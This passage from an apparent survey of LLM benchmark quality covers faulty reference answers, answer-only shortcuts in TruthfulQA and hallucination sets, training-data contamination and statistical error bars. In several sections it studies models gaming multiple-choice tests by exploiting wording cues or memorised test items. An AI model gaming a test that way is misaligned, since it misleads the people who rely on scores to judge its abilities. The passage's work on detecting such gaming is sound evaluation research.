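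In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), model auditors flagged 279 of the 1,047 test answers in MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. Physicians reviewed seven of the flags and agreed with all of them, but such a small check can't rule out that many of the flags are wrong. If only 65% were correct, all seven in a sample would still be correct about 5% of the time.

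Models can also miss most errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined the labels in a collection of scanned documents sorted by type. An automatic method estimated that 2% to 6% of the test labels were wrong, whereas human reviewers found that 11.8% were wrong or doubtful. The method caught at most 23% of the wrong labels, because it relied on a model that had trained on the same collection and learned its mistakes. A factuality benchmark could have a similar problem if the auditing model and the question writer relied on the same inaccurate page.

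Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected 96 of the 1,082 items in a test of questions about long documents and removed another ten because they were about a document missing from the benchmark's files. One of the corrected items asked how much Amazon's allowance for returned goods had changed in a year. The allowance fell from 156 to 62, but the reference answer was 60.3% instead of −60.3%.

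Zhang found the errors by examining questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for. The paper acknowledges that this leaves the overall error rate unknown. The 106 corrections are 9.8% of the items, but Zhang looked where errors were most likely, so 9.8% is a poor guide to the unchecked items. The search would also have missed any item where the system gave the same wrong answer as the benchmark.

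Repairs can introduce new faults. One question asked for a company's total debt without specifying whether to include leases. Zhang first changed it to ask for all debt plus all lease liabilities, then noticed that "all debt" could include $41 million of short-term borrowing mentioned only in a note. The final version lists the balance sheet lines to add up.

### Correcting answers towards what models say

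Searching only where a model disagrees with the benchmark can favour that model, even if every correction is right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong. Models M and N each get 800 of the 900 sound questions right. On the faulty ones, each gives the true answer to 60, matches the wrong reference answer on 10 and makes a different mistake on 30. Their answers to the faulty questions are unrelated. Reviewers then check every question that M appears to have failed and correct all the errors they find:

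| | True number right | Score before the audit | Score after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 860 | 810 | 870 |
| Model N | 860 | 810 | 855 |

The reviewers never see the 10 questions where M matched a wrong answer, so M keeps that credit. N probably gave the true answer to six of those questions but gets no credit. The audit has created a gap of 1.5 percentage points between two equally accurate models.

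Seo and colleagues' results may contain a bias of this kind. Before their corrections, a small specialised model called MiniCheck ranked second of nine, just ahead of OpenAI's o1. Afterwards it ranked fifth, and o1 ranked second. They excluded the four models that had flagged the examples from the ranking to avoid an unfair advantage, but two of those four were also from OpenAI, and o1's judgements may tend to match theirs. The new labels are probably better than the old ones, because two people confirmed each change, so any bias would come from the choice of which labels to check.

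The ambiguous examples show how strongly this selection can affect scores. When Seo and colleagues tested models on them with the original labels, o1's F1 was 9.4, probably far lower than it would have got by guessing, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. They suggest this is because the source benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. A simpler explanation may be that an example entered this group only if a strong model had disagreed with its label, so other strong models were likely to disagree too.

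Having models also propose the new answers adds a further risk, since a reviewer may accept a confident explanation that is wrong. Models suggested some of the repairs in HLE-Verified, but Zhai and colleagues left the final decision to experts and did not treat agreement among models as proof. Most of the team work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points from the repairs. The other models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured Alibaba's model.

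Reviewers can reduce these risks by answering each question themselves before seeing the reference answer or the model's. They can also use models from several developers to find suspicious items, and add a random sample of items that no model flagged. Zhang changed a reference answer only when the document showed it was wrong. In about 95 other cases, a capable system's answer differed from the reference answer, but Zhang could not prove the reference answer wrong and kept it. Nearly all the corrections come with the page or calculation that supports them, so others can check them without trusting the system that prompted them.

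## Testing whether the questions can be passed on wording alone

A multiple-choice test with perfect reference answers can still be easy to pass without knowing anything if the right options look different from the wrong ones. For example, if the longest option is usually correct, always choosing it will earn a good score. Researchers check for such shortcuts by hiding the question and seeing how often a program still picks the right answer. TruthfulQA still has a shortcut, even though its builders have already repaired it once.

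### What TruthfulQA was built to measure

Lin and colleagues wrote the 817 questions to provoke false statements that are common in models' training text, such as the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. They tried questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them.

Odd phrasing could also have caused the models' mistakes, so the researchers changed one to three words in some questions to turn them into ordinary ones. For example, GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions but worse on the originals, which is good evidence that misconceptions caused many of the failures.

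In the main form of the test, a model writes its own answers and people judge whether they are true. The best score in 2021 was 58%, from GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness, but this is inflated because "No comment" counts as truthful. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of those from a person with internet access.

The questions also come in a multiple-choice form. Lin and colleagues calculated how likely the model was to give each answer separately, so the model never compared them. Other researchers later showed models all the options at once, so the models could compare them.

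### Picking an answer without the question

In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, and Mark Kurzeja showed how much a test-taker could gain by comparing the options. One question asks whether water can be turned into wine. In shortened form, the options are:

1. No.
2. Yes, miracles allow it.
3. Yes, Jesus did it.
4. Yes, it can.

If option 2 or 3 were right, option 4 would be right too. Only one option can be right, so 2 and 3 must be wrong. Another rule is to pick the odd one out, which here is the only "no".

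On 256 questions, random guessing would get 22.4% right and picking the odd one out would get 73%. Using whichever rule leaves fewer options, then guessing among them, would get 79.6%. This last figure is a theoretical one based on labelling the questions by hand, and Turner acknowledges that it may be slightly too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 66.6% when it applied the rules without seeing the questions.

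TruthfulQA's builders saw a draft and responded with a new version. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) paired each question with one true and one false answer, matched in length and format where possible. With only two options, a model can't choose an answer by finding the odd one out. Models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated, and nearly all the models did better on the new one, so they concluded that models had probably not been exploiting the old version much.

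The higher scores are weak evidence for this, because cutting the options to two raises the blind-guessing score to 50%. The correlation is better evidence, though it could also appear if all the models had used the shortcut to a similar extent.

### Six features of an answer's style

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested the repaired version, which has 790 pairs of answers. They measured six features of each answer without looking at its meaning. Four of them differ like this on average:

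| Feature | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with a negation, such as "No" or "Nothing" | 25% | 6% |
| Negation words per answer | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Hedges, such as "probably", per 100 words | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Words per answer | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The other two features are the average length of the words and the share of words that are different from one another.

A logistic regression combines the features into a probability that an answer is true. If *z*₁ to *z*₆ are the features, rescaled to have the same spread, and *b*₀ to *b*₆ are weights learned from labelled answers, then

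*s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*z*₁ + … + *b*₆*z*₆

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

The researchers trained this classifier on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every pair. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true answers get probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true answer has the higher probability in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC for TruthfulQA was 0.715.

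Most of the signal comes from negation. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, partly because the questions cover myths. The true answer to a question about a superstition, for example, is often that nothing will happen. But a model that simply picks denials would look more truthful than it is.

Namjoo and colleagues point out that their classifier's accuracy is above 66.9%, the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026, but they acknowledge that the two figures measure different things. The comparison also makes the shortcut look more powerful than it is, because Evans and colleagues had already found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the two-option version.

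In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger program, the small language model Qwen3-4B, on the answer options alone. It picked the right option 83% of the time. Some of that success may come from knowledge, since a model doesn't need the question to rule out watermelons growing in a stomach. The six features contain no such knowledge, so their lower score of 68.9% is clearer evidence of a problem with wording.

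### Larger leaks in hallucination benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same test on 13 other benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting invented answers | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting invented medical answers | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Rejecting misconceptions | 68.9% | 0.715 |
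| FEVER | Checking claims against evidence | 54.8% | 0.578 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 75.0% | 0.542 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 50.2% | 0.509 |

OpenBookQA shows why AUC is a better measure than accuracy. Three-quarters of its options are wrong, so a program that labels every option wrong is 75% accurate even though it can't tell right options from wrong ones.

In HaluEval QA, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Turner and Kurzeja found that a rule based only on whether an answer is longer than 27 characters would classify 93.3% of them correctly, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. HaluBench has the same problem because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. MedHallu pairs conclusions from medical research with false answers written by a model. Its wording also helps give away the false answers, but length is only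 part of the reason, since word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710.

A hallucination detector can appear to work when it has only learned to recognise how the test dataset was made. *PARALLAX* (2026) examined six widely used datasets and found that giving a model ready-made answers, instead of letting it write its own, raised detectors' AUC by up to 0.43 in four of them. When this was controlled for, most established detectors did little better than chance.

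Length can still be a sign of hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, and that detecting them by length alone often works as well as more complex methods. But the labels came from a language model acting as judge, and such judges sometimes penalise long answers for harmless extra details, so the true relationship between length and hallucination may be weaker.

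### Removing the pairs that leak most

Namjoo and colleagues reduced TruthfulQA's leak with a procedure called Audit-Prune. It gives each pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the overall pattern. If *d*₁ to *d*₆ are the differences between the true and false answers on the six features, in standard deviations, the score is

|*b*₁*d*₁| + … + |*b*₆*d*₆|

leaving out any feature on which the pair goes against the pattern. Suppose that negation words have a weight of 0.8 and word count has a weight of 0.2. A true answer with 1.5 standard deviations more negation than the false one adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the score. If it is also shorter, its length adds nothing, because true answers are longer on average.

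The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is no more than 0.53. It then puts back any removed pairs that don't push the AUC over this limit. This left 476 pairs, including 89 restored ones, on which the classifier had an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%.

AFLite, an older method that removes the answers a classifier can most easily predict from their numerical representations, left an AUC of 0.603 at the same size. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because Audit-Prune targets the six features used to calculate the AUC.

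Pruning also changed the mix of topics. It kept all 11 questions about confusion over location, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics. The smaller set is therefore a weaker test of whether a model repeats superstitions, which was one of the original purposes.

To see whether the pruning affected comparisons, the researchers ranked 14 open models on both sets. The rank correlation was 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of 476 pairs. About 8% of the random subsets had a lower correlation than the pruned one, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The correlation is high partly because every pair in the smaller set is also in the full set. The models ranged from distilgpt2 to Qwen2.5-14B, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

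Removing one shortcut can leave others. Models that received only the answer options did worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options alone, it got 93% right on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Namjoo and colleagues warn that a low AUC on six features does not show that their subset is free of leaks.

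### Whether models use the shortcut

A classifier trained on a benchmark's labels can learn the style of the answers instead of whether they are true. Namjoo and colleagues showed this by training classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models and testing them on 131 new answer pairs in which the style was reversed. In a pair about whether juice cleanses detox the body, the false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice", and the true one is a plain statement without negation. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B got 26.7% of the reversed pairs right after training on the full TruthfulQA and 45.0% after training on the pruned set. Five of the nine classifiers did significantly better on the reversed pairs after training on the pruned set, while none changed significantly on another 131 pairs with natural wording.

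This is strong evidence against training a truth detector on the full set. It is much weaker evidence about a chatbot that takes the test without training on it, because the chatbot hasn't learned from TruthfulQA's labels that denials are usually right.

Tests suggest that models may ignore shortcuts in the answer options when they can see the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 commonsense questions to catch models that relied too much on the options. None of the 12 models they tested did. The result may not hold for newer models or for questions about misconceptions, which the study did not test.

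Models can also answer correctly without the question by reasoning well. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three science and general knowledge tests. GPT-5 got up to 55.7% right on ARC. The researchers read the written reasoning of three models and found some shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or worked out what the question probably was. When a model guessed the question and chose the right answer on ARC, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a high score without the question does not always mean the test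 is faulty.

### Checks before release

A benchmark builder can start by training a simple classifier on the answers alone, keeping all the answers to a question together when splitting the data. Repeating the test with randomly swapped labels shows what chance would produce. On TruthfulQA, the classifier's AUC was 0.715, while the swapped labels gave an average of 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so chance can't explain the result. Results are less certain on small benchmarks. On RTE, with 277 texts, the AUC was 0.500, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.435 to 0.571.

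In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) hide the question from strong models and ask them to choose an answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. They flag an item as having a shortcut if the model's answer is right but its guessed question is wrong. GPT-5, the best judge for comparing the guessed questions with the originals, agreed with people 82% of the time. The researchers also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so a model might remember some of the answers.

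Builders can prevent many shortcuts by balancing the style of the options. In one science question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" without seeing the question because the other options, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, all belong in a kitchen. Changing the right answer to "gas stove" removed the shortcut. A test of misconceptions also needs questions whose true answer is "yes", such as whether Venus is hotter than Mercury. Options written by a model need particular care. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, from four options to ten. Chandak and colleagues' classifier got 41% right without the question, compared with 10% for guessing.

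To test whether a model uses a wording cue, a benchmark builder can compare its scores on items where the cue points to the right answer and items where it points to the wrong one. If a model scored 95% when only the true answer started with a negation and 70% when only the false one did, it may be using the negation as a cue, though the second group of questions might also be harder.

Letting the model write its own answer removes the options. Using a set of mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues measured how well two scoring methods agreed with a check of whether the model's written answers were correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, multiple choice scored 0.26, and a small language model that compared written answers with the reference answer scored 0.97. If a test has to use options, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) suggests letting models reason only before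 they see the options. Across 15 benchmarks and 27 models, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance when reasoning was limited in this way.

Open answers are harder to mark on TruthfulQA than in mathematics. Its question about the location of Walt Disney's body has at least four true reference answers, ranging from the name of the cemetery to "in the U.S." A judge would need the whole list and a rule for whether to give "No comment" any credit.

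## Detecting contamination and limiting it

For most tests, contamination means that the model has seen the answers before. For a test of factual knowledge, it has to mean that the model has seen the test items themselves, because the model is supposed to have encountered the facts in its training text.

Suppose one model is trained on a biography that gives the artist Mohammed Racim's date of birth, June 24, 1896, and another on a copy of the benchmark's file, which lists each question with its answer. Both can correctly answer the benchmark's question about his date of birth, but only the second is contaminated. The biography would exist without the benchmark, and the first model was trained on it along with millions of other pages, so its correct answer is some evidence that it can answer similar questions. The file covers only the benchmark's questions, so a model that can answer 40%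 of questions about obscure facts might score 95% after memorising it, but still answer only 40% of the questions that the benchmark left out.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchleaking", where test items enter training, from "benchmaxxing", where a developer optimises for a benchmark without training on its items. For example, a developer could train a model many times over on the Wikipedia pages behind the questions without using the questions themselves. For a test of obscure facts, this could raise the score almost as much as benchleaking.

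A model with a search tool can also find the answers during the test if they are on a public page with the questions. *AA-Omniscience* avoids this by giving models no tools, but a benchmark that tests search can't. Its builders can block the sites that host the questions, though copies elsewhere may get through. They can also check the search logs for pages that contain both a question and its answer. This check should work well for artificial questions, such as the sum of three boxers' birth years, because no ordinary page would contain them. Private questions are safer, but every search still reveals part of a question to the company that runs the search engine.

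### How items reach the training data

The simplest way for a benchmark to enter training data is as a copied file, because developers gather text from much of the web, including sites where researchers post benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists three other routes: blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, practice sets that developers use in later training, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score.

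Developers often filter out exact copies of test items, but altered versions can get past the filter. A quiz site might ask which Algerian artist was born on June 24, 1896, or a French site might translate the original question. A model that has memorised the item might write practice questions about Racim, which then become training data for another model. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes such synthetic data among the routes that exact filtering misses. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites earlier work in which paraphrased or translated test items got past the usual filters and a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level on the leaked benchmarks.

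### What each detection method can miss

**Text overlap.** The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions, but few developers release that data. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web instead. They searched for 513 MMLU questions, nine per subject, and flagged a question if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. This method can flag questions that never entered a model's training data and miss ones that entered it in different words. On a factual test, finding the answer online would be weak evidence of contamination, because the answer to a fair question should be there.

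The paper also estimates that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. This estimate is the product of each category's accuracy, the share of flagged questions, and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than a measurement.

**Likelihood tests.** A model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text it has trained on. For an item of *n* tokens, the average loss is

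Loss = −(1/*n*) · (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *pₙ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the item. But a common question about a famous fact also has a low loss, while an item that the model saw only once may not stand out. The test also needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

**Completing hidden parts.** Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each question, told the model which option was correct and asked for the missing text. This check is promising for factual tests because a biography or textbook would contain the right answer but not the benchmark's particular wrong options. On average, six models reproduced the hidden option exactly for 14.2% of questions and matched at least half of its words for 45.8%.

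In a second task, the models filled in a missing word in the question, and 47.4% of their answers were exactly right. Counting partial matches on the first task and exact matches on the second, Reddy and Karmakar flagged 72.5% of the questions. This figure is probably far too high, because they compare the second task with picking a word at random, and anyone can complete "Which planet in the solar ___ is the largest?" without having seen the question. On the first task, a knowledgeable model could sometimes guess the hidden wrong option, such as another moon of Saturn. SimpleQA has no options to hide, so only the second, weaker task would work there.

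If a model has memorised the wording of a benchmark question, its accuracy should fall when the question is rephrased. On a set of 100 MMLU questions, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% after paraphrasing, and to 54.5% when the question described its subject indirectly instead of naming it. However, an indirect question can be harder even for a model that has never seen the original, because the model must first work out what the subject is. A model may also have learned the answer well enough to recognise the question in any wording, so its accuracy wouldn't fall.

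Entirely new questions avoid that second problem. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a private imitation of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower than on the original. New factual questions would have to cover facts as obscure as those in the original benchmark, or a difference in difficulty could look like contamination.

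Song and colleagues tested for contamination using 100 multiple-choice questions. Several copies of a model each deleted part of a question, rewrote it and added irrelevant text, and another copy answered from the combined results. Some models did better this way than when a single copy passed on the whole question. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that scattered clues had triggered recall of memorized benchmark content. But the copies that rewrote each question had all received the original, and their versions may have contained useful hints, so the result is weak evidence of contamination.

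### Why reasoning models are harder to check

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models and tested whether ten detection methods would notice. They trained an ordinary model on half of the questions from six mathematics and science tests, along with worked answers from a stronger model. Then they gave it reinforcement learning on other material. The table shows the AUC for some of the methods, which here is the chance that a question from the training half looks more familiar than one from the other half:

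| Method | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Average loss | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Min-K%, which uses only the least likely tokens | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Max-K%, which uses only the most likely tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 |

After reinforcement learning, the contaminated model still scored about 5 points higher on average than a model trained the same way on clean data, so it still benefited from having seen the questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker evidence of contamination to clipping, a common step in reinforcement learning that limits how much one response can change the model. Without clipping, the AUC for average loss fell by 0.02 instead of 0.14.

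They also contaminated four models that could already reason. Average scores rose by 11.8 points for a model based on Llama 8B and by 9.4, 4.8 and 2.7 points for the others, an average of about 7 points. Most detection methods did little better than chance on these models, partly because the models had also become more confident on questions they hadn't seen.

None of the six tests was mainly about recalling facts. A worked solution to one algebra problem can help with the next, but learning Racim's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's. The two halves of a factual benchmark might therefore remain easier to tell apart, but this needs testing.

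### How much contamination raises a score

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure directly, using 2,048 four-option programming tasks in which the right option depended on an invented code. For example, a task might ask for all records above the threshold registered under a certain code and offer four thresholds. Nobody could work out the answer without having seen the register.

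Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for each model and programming language. One learned the codes for half of the tasks and the other learned the rest. Every task therefore had one version of the model that had seen its code and one that hadn't. Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, the same as guessing. These are the gains from exposure, in percentage points:

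| Model and language | Original wording | Paraphrased | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

These questions aren't factual, but as with birthdays, a model has either learned the codes or has to guess. The size of the gains depends on the set-up, which included repeating each training record 32 times, so the gains can't be used as a standard correction for other benchmarks.

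Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test into the training data of small models. Scores changed little with up to 10 copies but rose sharply with about 100. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. The same number would be a far smaller share of a leading model's training data, so the threshold of 100 probably doesn't apply there.

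In this experiment, the gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The result may differ from *LeakScale*'s because Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce whole solutions from memory, and did worse on longer ones, whereas Singh's only had to pick the right option. Giving a short factual answer seems closer to Singh's tasks, so a factual score that does not drop when the questions are paraphrased is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

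*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, looks for leaks in real models and includes some factual questions. It covers 20 benchmarks and four base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, then kept writing after its answer. If it then reproduced another test item word for word, with the correct answer, that item counted as leaked. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base even copied a spelling mistake from the coding test HumanEval.

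No model leaked more than 0.3% of TriviaQA. On OpenBookQA, the elementary science test, ERNIE leaked 85.4% of the items and the other three leaked none. The paper then recalculated each model's average over all 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
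| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last in the adjusted scores. But these scores are not estimates of how the models would have done without the leaks, since the models might have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. If ERNIE would have answered three-quarters of its leaked questions correctly, the leaks would have added about 4 points instead of 16.6. The method also misses paraphrased items and any that a model memorised but didn't write out. It can produce false matches too. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, probably because its questions come in nearly identical pairs.

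### Private, renewed and invented questions

A private split, like those in FACTS, keeps questions off the web, but a company still receives every question when an evaluator tests its model through its online service. Running the model on the evaluator's own computers would prevent this, but few companies would hand over a leading model. Outsiders also can't check private reference answers for mistakes. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe a scheme that runs the model on the questions inside a secure computing environment and allows audits of the questions.

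Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions gives developers less time to train on each set, though new public questions soon enter training data as well. Some of these benchmarks use questions about events that happened after a model's training ended. Such questions suit tests that give the model documents or a search tool, but a test of what the model learned in training needs new questions about facts from before training ended.

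Another way to limit contamination is to test models on invented facts. Roig's benchmark, RIKER, starts with a database of fictional tenants, landlords and employees. A program uses templates to turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, then generates questions whose answers it can get from the database. One question might ask for the total monthly rent across all of a landlord's leases. Changing the program's random seed produces new people, documents and answers.

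When RIKER was checked with four models and four sets of documents, the best models' accuracy varied by less than 2% and the ranking stayed the same. The benchmark also includes questions about people who appear in none of the documents, so any specific answer must be made up. With documents totalling about 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 88.6% of all questions correctly but invented answers to 40.9% of the questions designed to catch this.

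Tests set in an invented world are well suited to measuring faithfulness, because a model that misreads a document can't rely on memory instead. For the same reason, they can't measure what a model already knows about the real world. A developer with the program that generates the tests could also produce unlimited practice material in the same style.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but not train on. When a model reads a question, it stores intermediate results as numbers and uses them to write its reply. The benchmark would publish those numbers and the reference answers but not the words of the questions. Standard training needs the words, so the numbers would be of little use for it.

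This is still a proposal, and it has several problems. The numbers come from one model, so every other model needs a translation, which could introduce errors. Readers can't check questions that they can't read. For one older model, the numbers for 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes without compression. Researchers have also recovered text from such numbers in some types of model. A simpler attack may work too, since a model that can answer the hidden question could probably also repeat it when instructed to.

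### Public and private scores on AA-Omniscience

When a benchmark has both public and private questions, evaluators can compare a model's scores on the two sets. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it released AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026. The public and private net scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average.

Together, the two figures rule out a large, widespread advantage on the public questions, and both are necessary. If every model had gained 10 points on those questions, the correlation would be unchanged, but the average difference would show the gain. The average difference would be zero if half the models had gained 10 points and the other half had lost 10, but the correlation would be lower.

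The comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for one model, because a 20-point gain by a single model on the public questions would change the average difference by only 0.23 points. It also wouldn't reveal contamination that affected both sets equally, for example if a developer had kept the questions its service received from Artificial Analysis during testing.

The timing also limits what the result shows. The company had removed the 600 questions it published with the first version, so the current public questions presumably came out with v1.1. Models that already existed couldn't have trained on the published questions. The close match is therefore mainly evidence that the two sets are equally difficult, and it is a useful baseline for checking later models.

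Suppose 600 of the 3,000 questions are public, and a model released next year has a net score of 58 on those and 49 on the rest. Its gap is 9 points, or 9.2 points above the baseline of −0.2. For a model that answers about 70% of the questions correctly and 20% incorrectly, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 7 points, so this one would suggest contamination. The gap would raise the model's overall score by only 1.8 points, because four-fifths of the questions are private.

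## Testing whether a score is repeatable and supports the claim made for it

Even without contamination, a model's score can vary by chance. The model might score slightly higher or lower on another 1,000 questions of the same kind, and it might answer the same questions differently on a second run. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

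### The margin of error on a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. If *p* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of questions, the standard error, which measures how much the score typically varies by chance, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × SE. For a model that gets 72% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is 0.0142, so the interval is 72% ± 2.8 points, or 69.2% to 74.8%. If researchers drew many sets of 1,000 questions from the same pool, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

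The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Scores for long answers have the same problem when each claim is counted separately, because a model that confuses the subject of a biography with a namesake will get most of the claims wrong.

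### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose that model A gets 72% and model B gets 75%. Treated as separate results, the 3-point difference has a margin of 3.9 points, so it could easily be luck. But both models answered the same 1,000 questions, and their results can be matched up:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 660 | 60 |
| A wrong | 90 | 190 |

Only the 150 questions on which one model succeeded and the other failed help to separate them. If *b* is the number that only B got right and *c* the number that only A got right, the standard error of the difference is

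SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

which here is 0.0122. The difference is now 3 ± 2.4 points, so B's lead is unlikely to be luck. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision. It depends on the two models finding the same questions hard. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would split on about 390 questions and pairing would gain nothing. An evaluator also needs each model's result on every question, which leaderboards often leave out.

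Running each model several times and averaging the results helps further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between one model's answers to the same question from the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. Averaging reduces only the variation between answers, but in most of the paired comparisons that Wang studied, this was the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, these are the smallest differences that would count as statistically significant for a model with 50% accuracy:

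| Method | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Separate results, one run | 11 points |
| Separate results, averaged runs | 8 points |
| Paired results, one run | 8 points |
| Paired results, averaged runs | 2 to 4 points |

Wang's main examples are coding and mathematics tests. Averaging may help less with facts that a model either always or never gets right.

### These questions or questions like them

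Whether the margin of error should account for the choice of questions depends on the claim. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions the test could have included. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published their work as NIST AI 800-3.

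Imagine a model that always answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, always fails 200, and has a 60% chance on each of the other 200. Its expected score is 72%, with these margins:

| Runs | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 1.4 points | ± 2.8 points |
| 10 | ± 0.4 points | ± 2.5 points |

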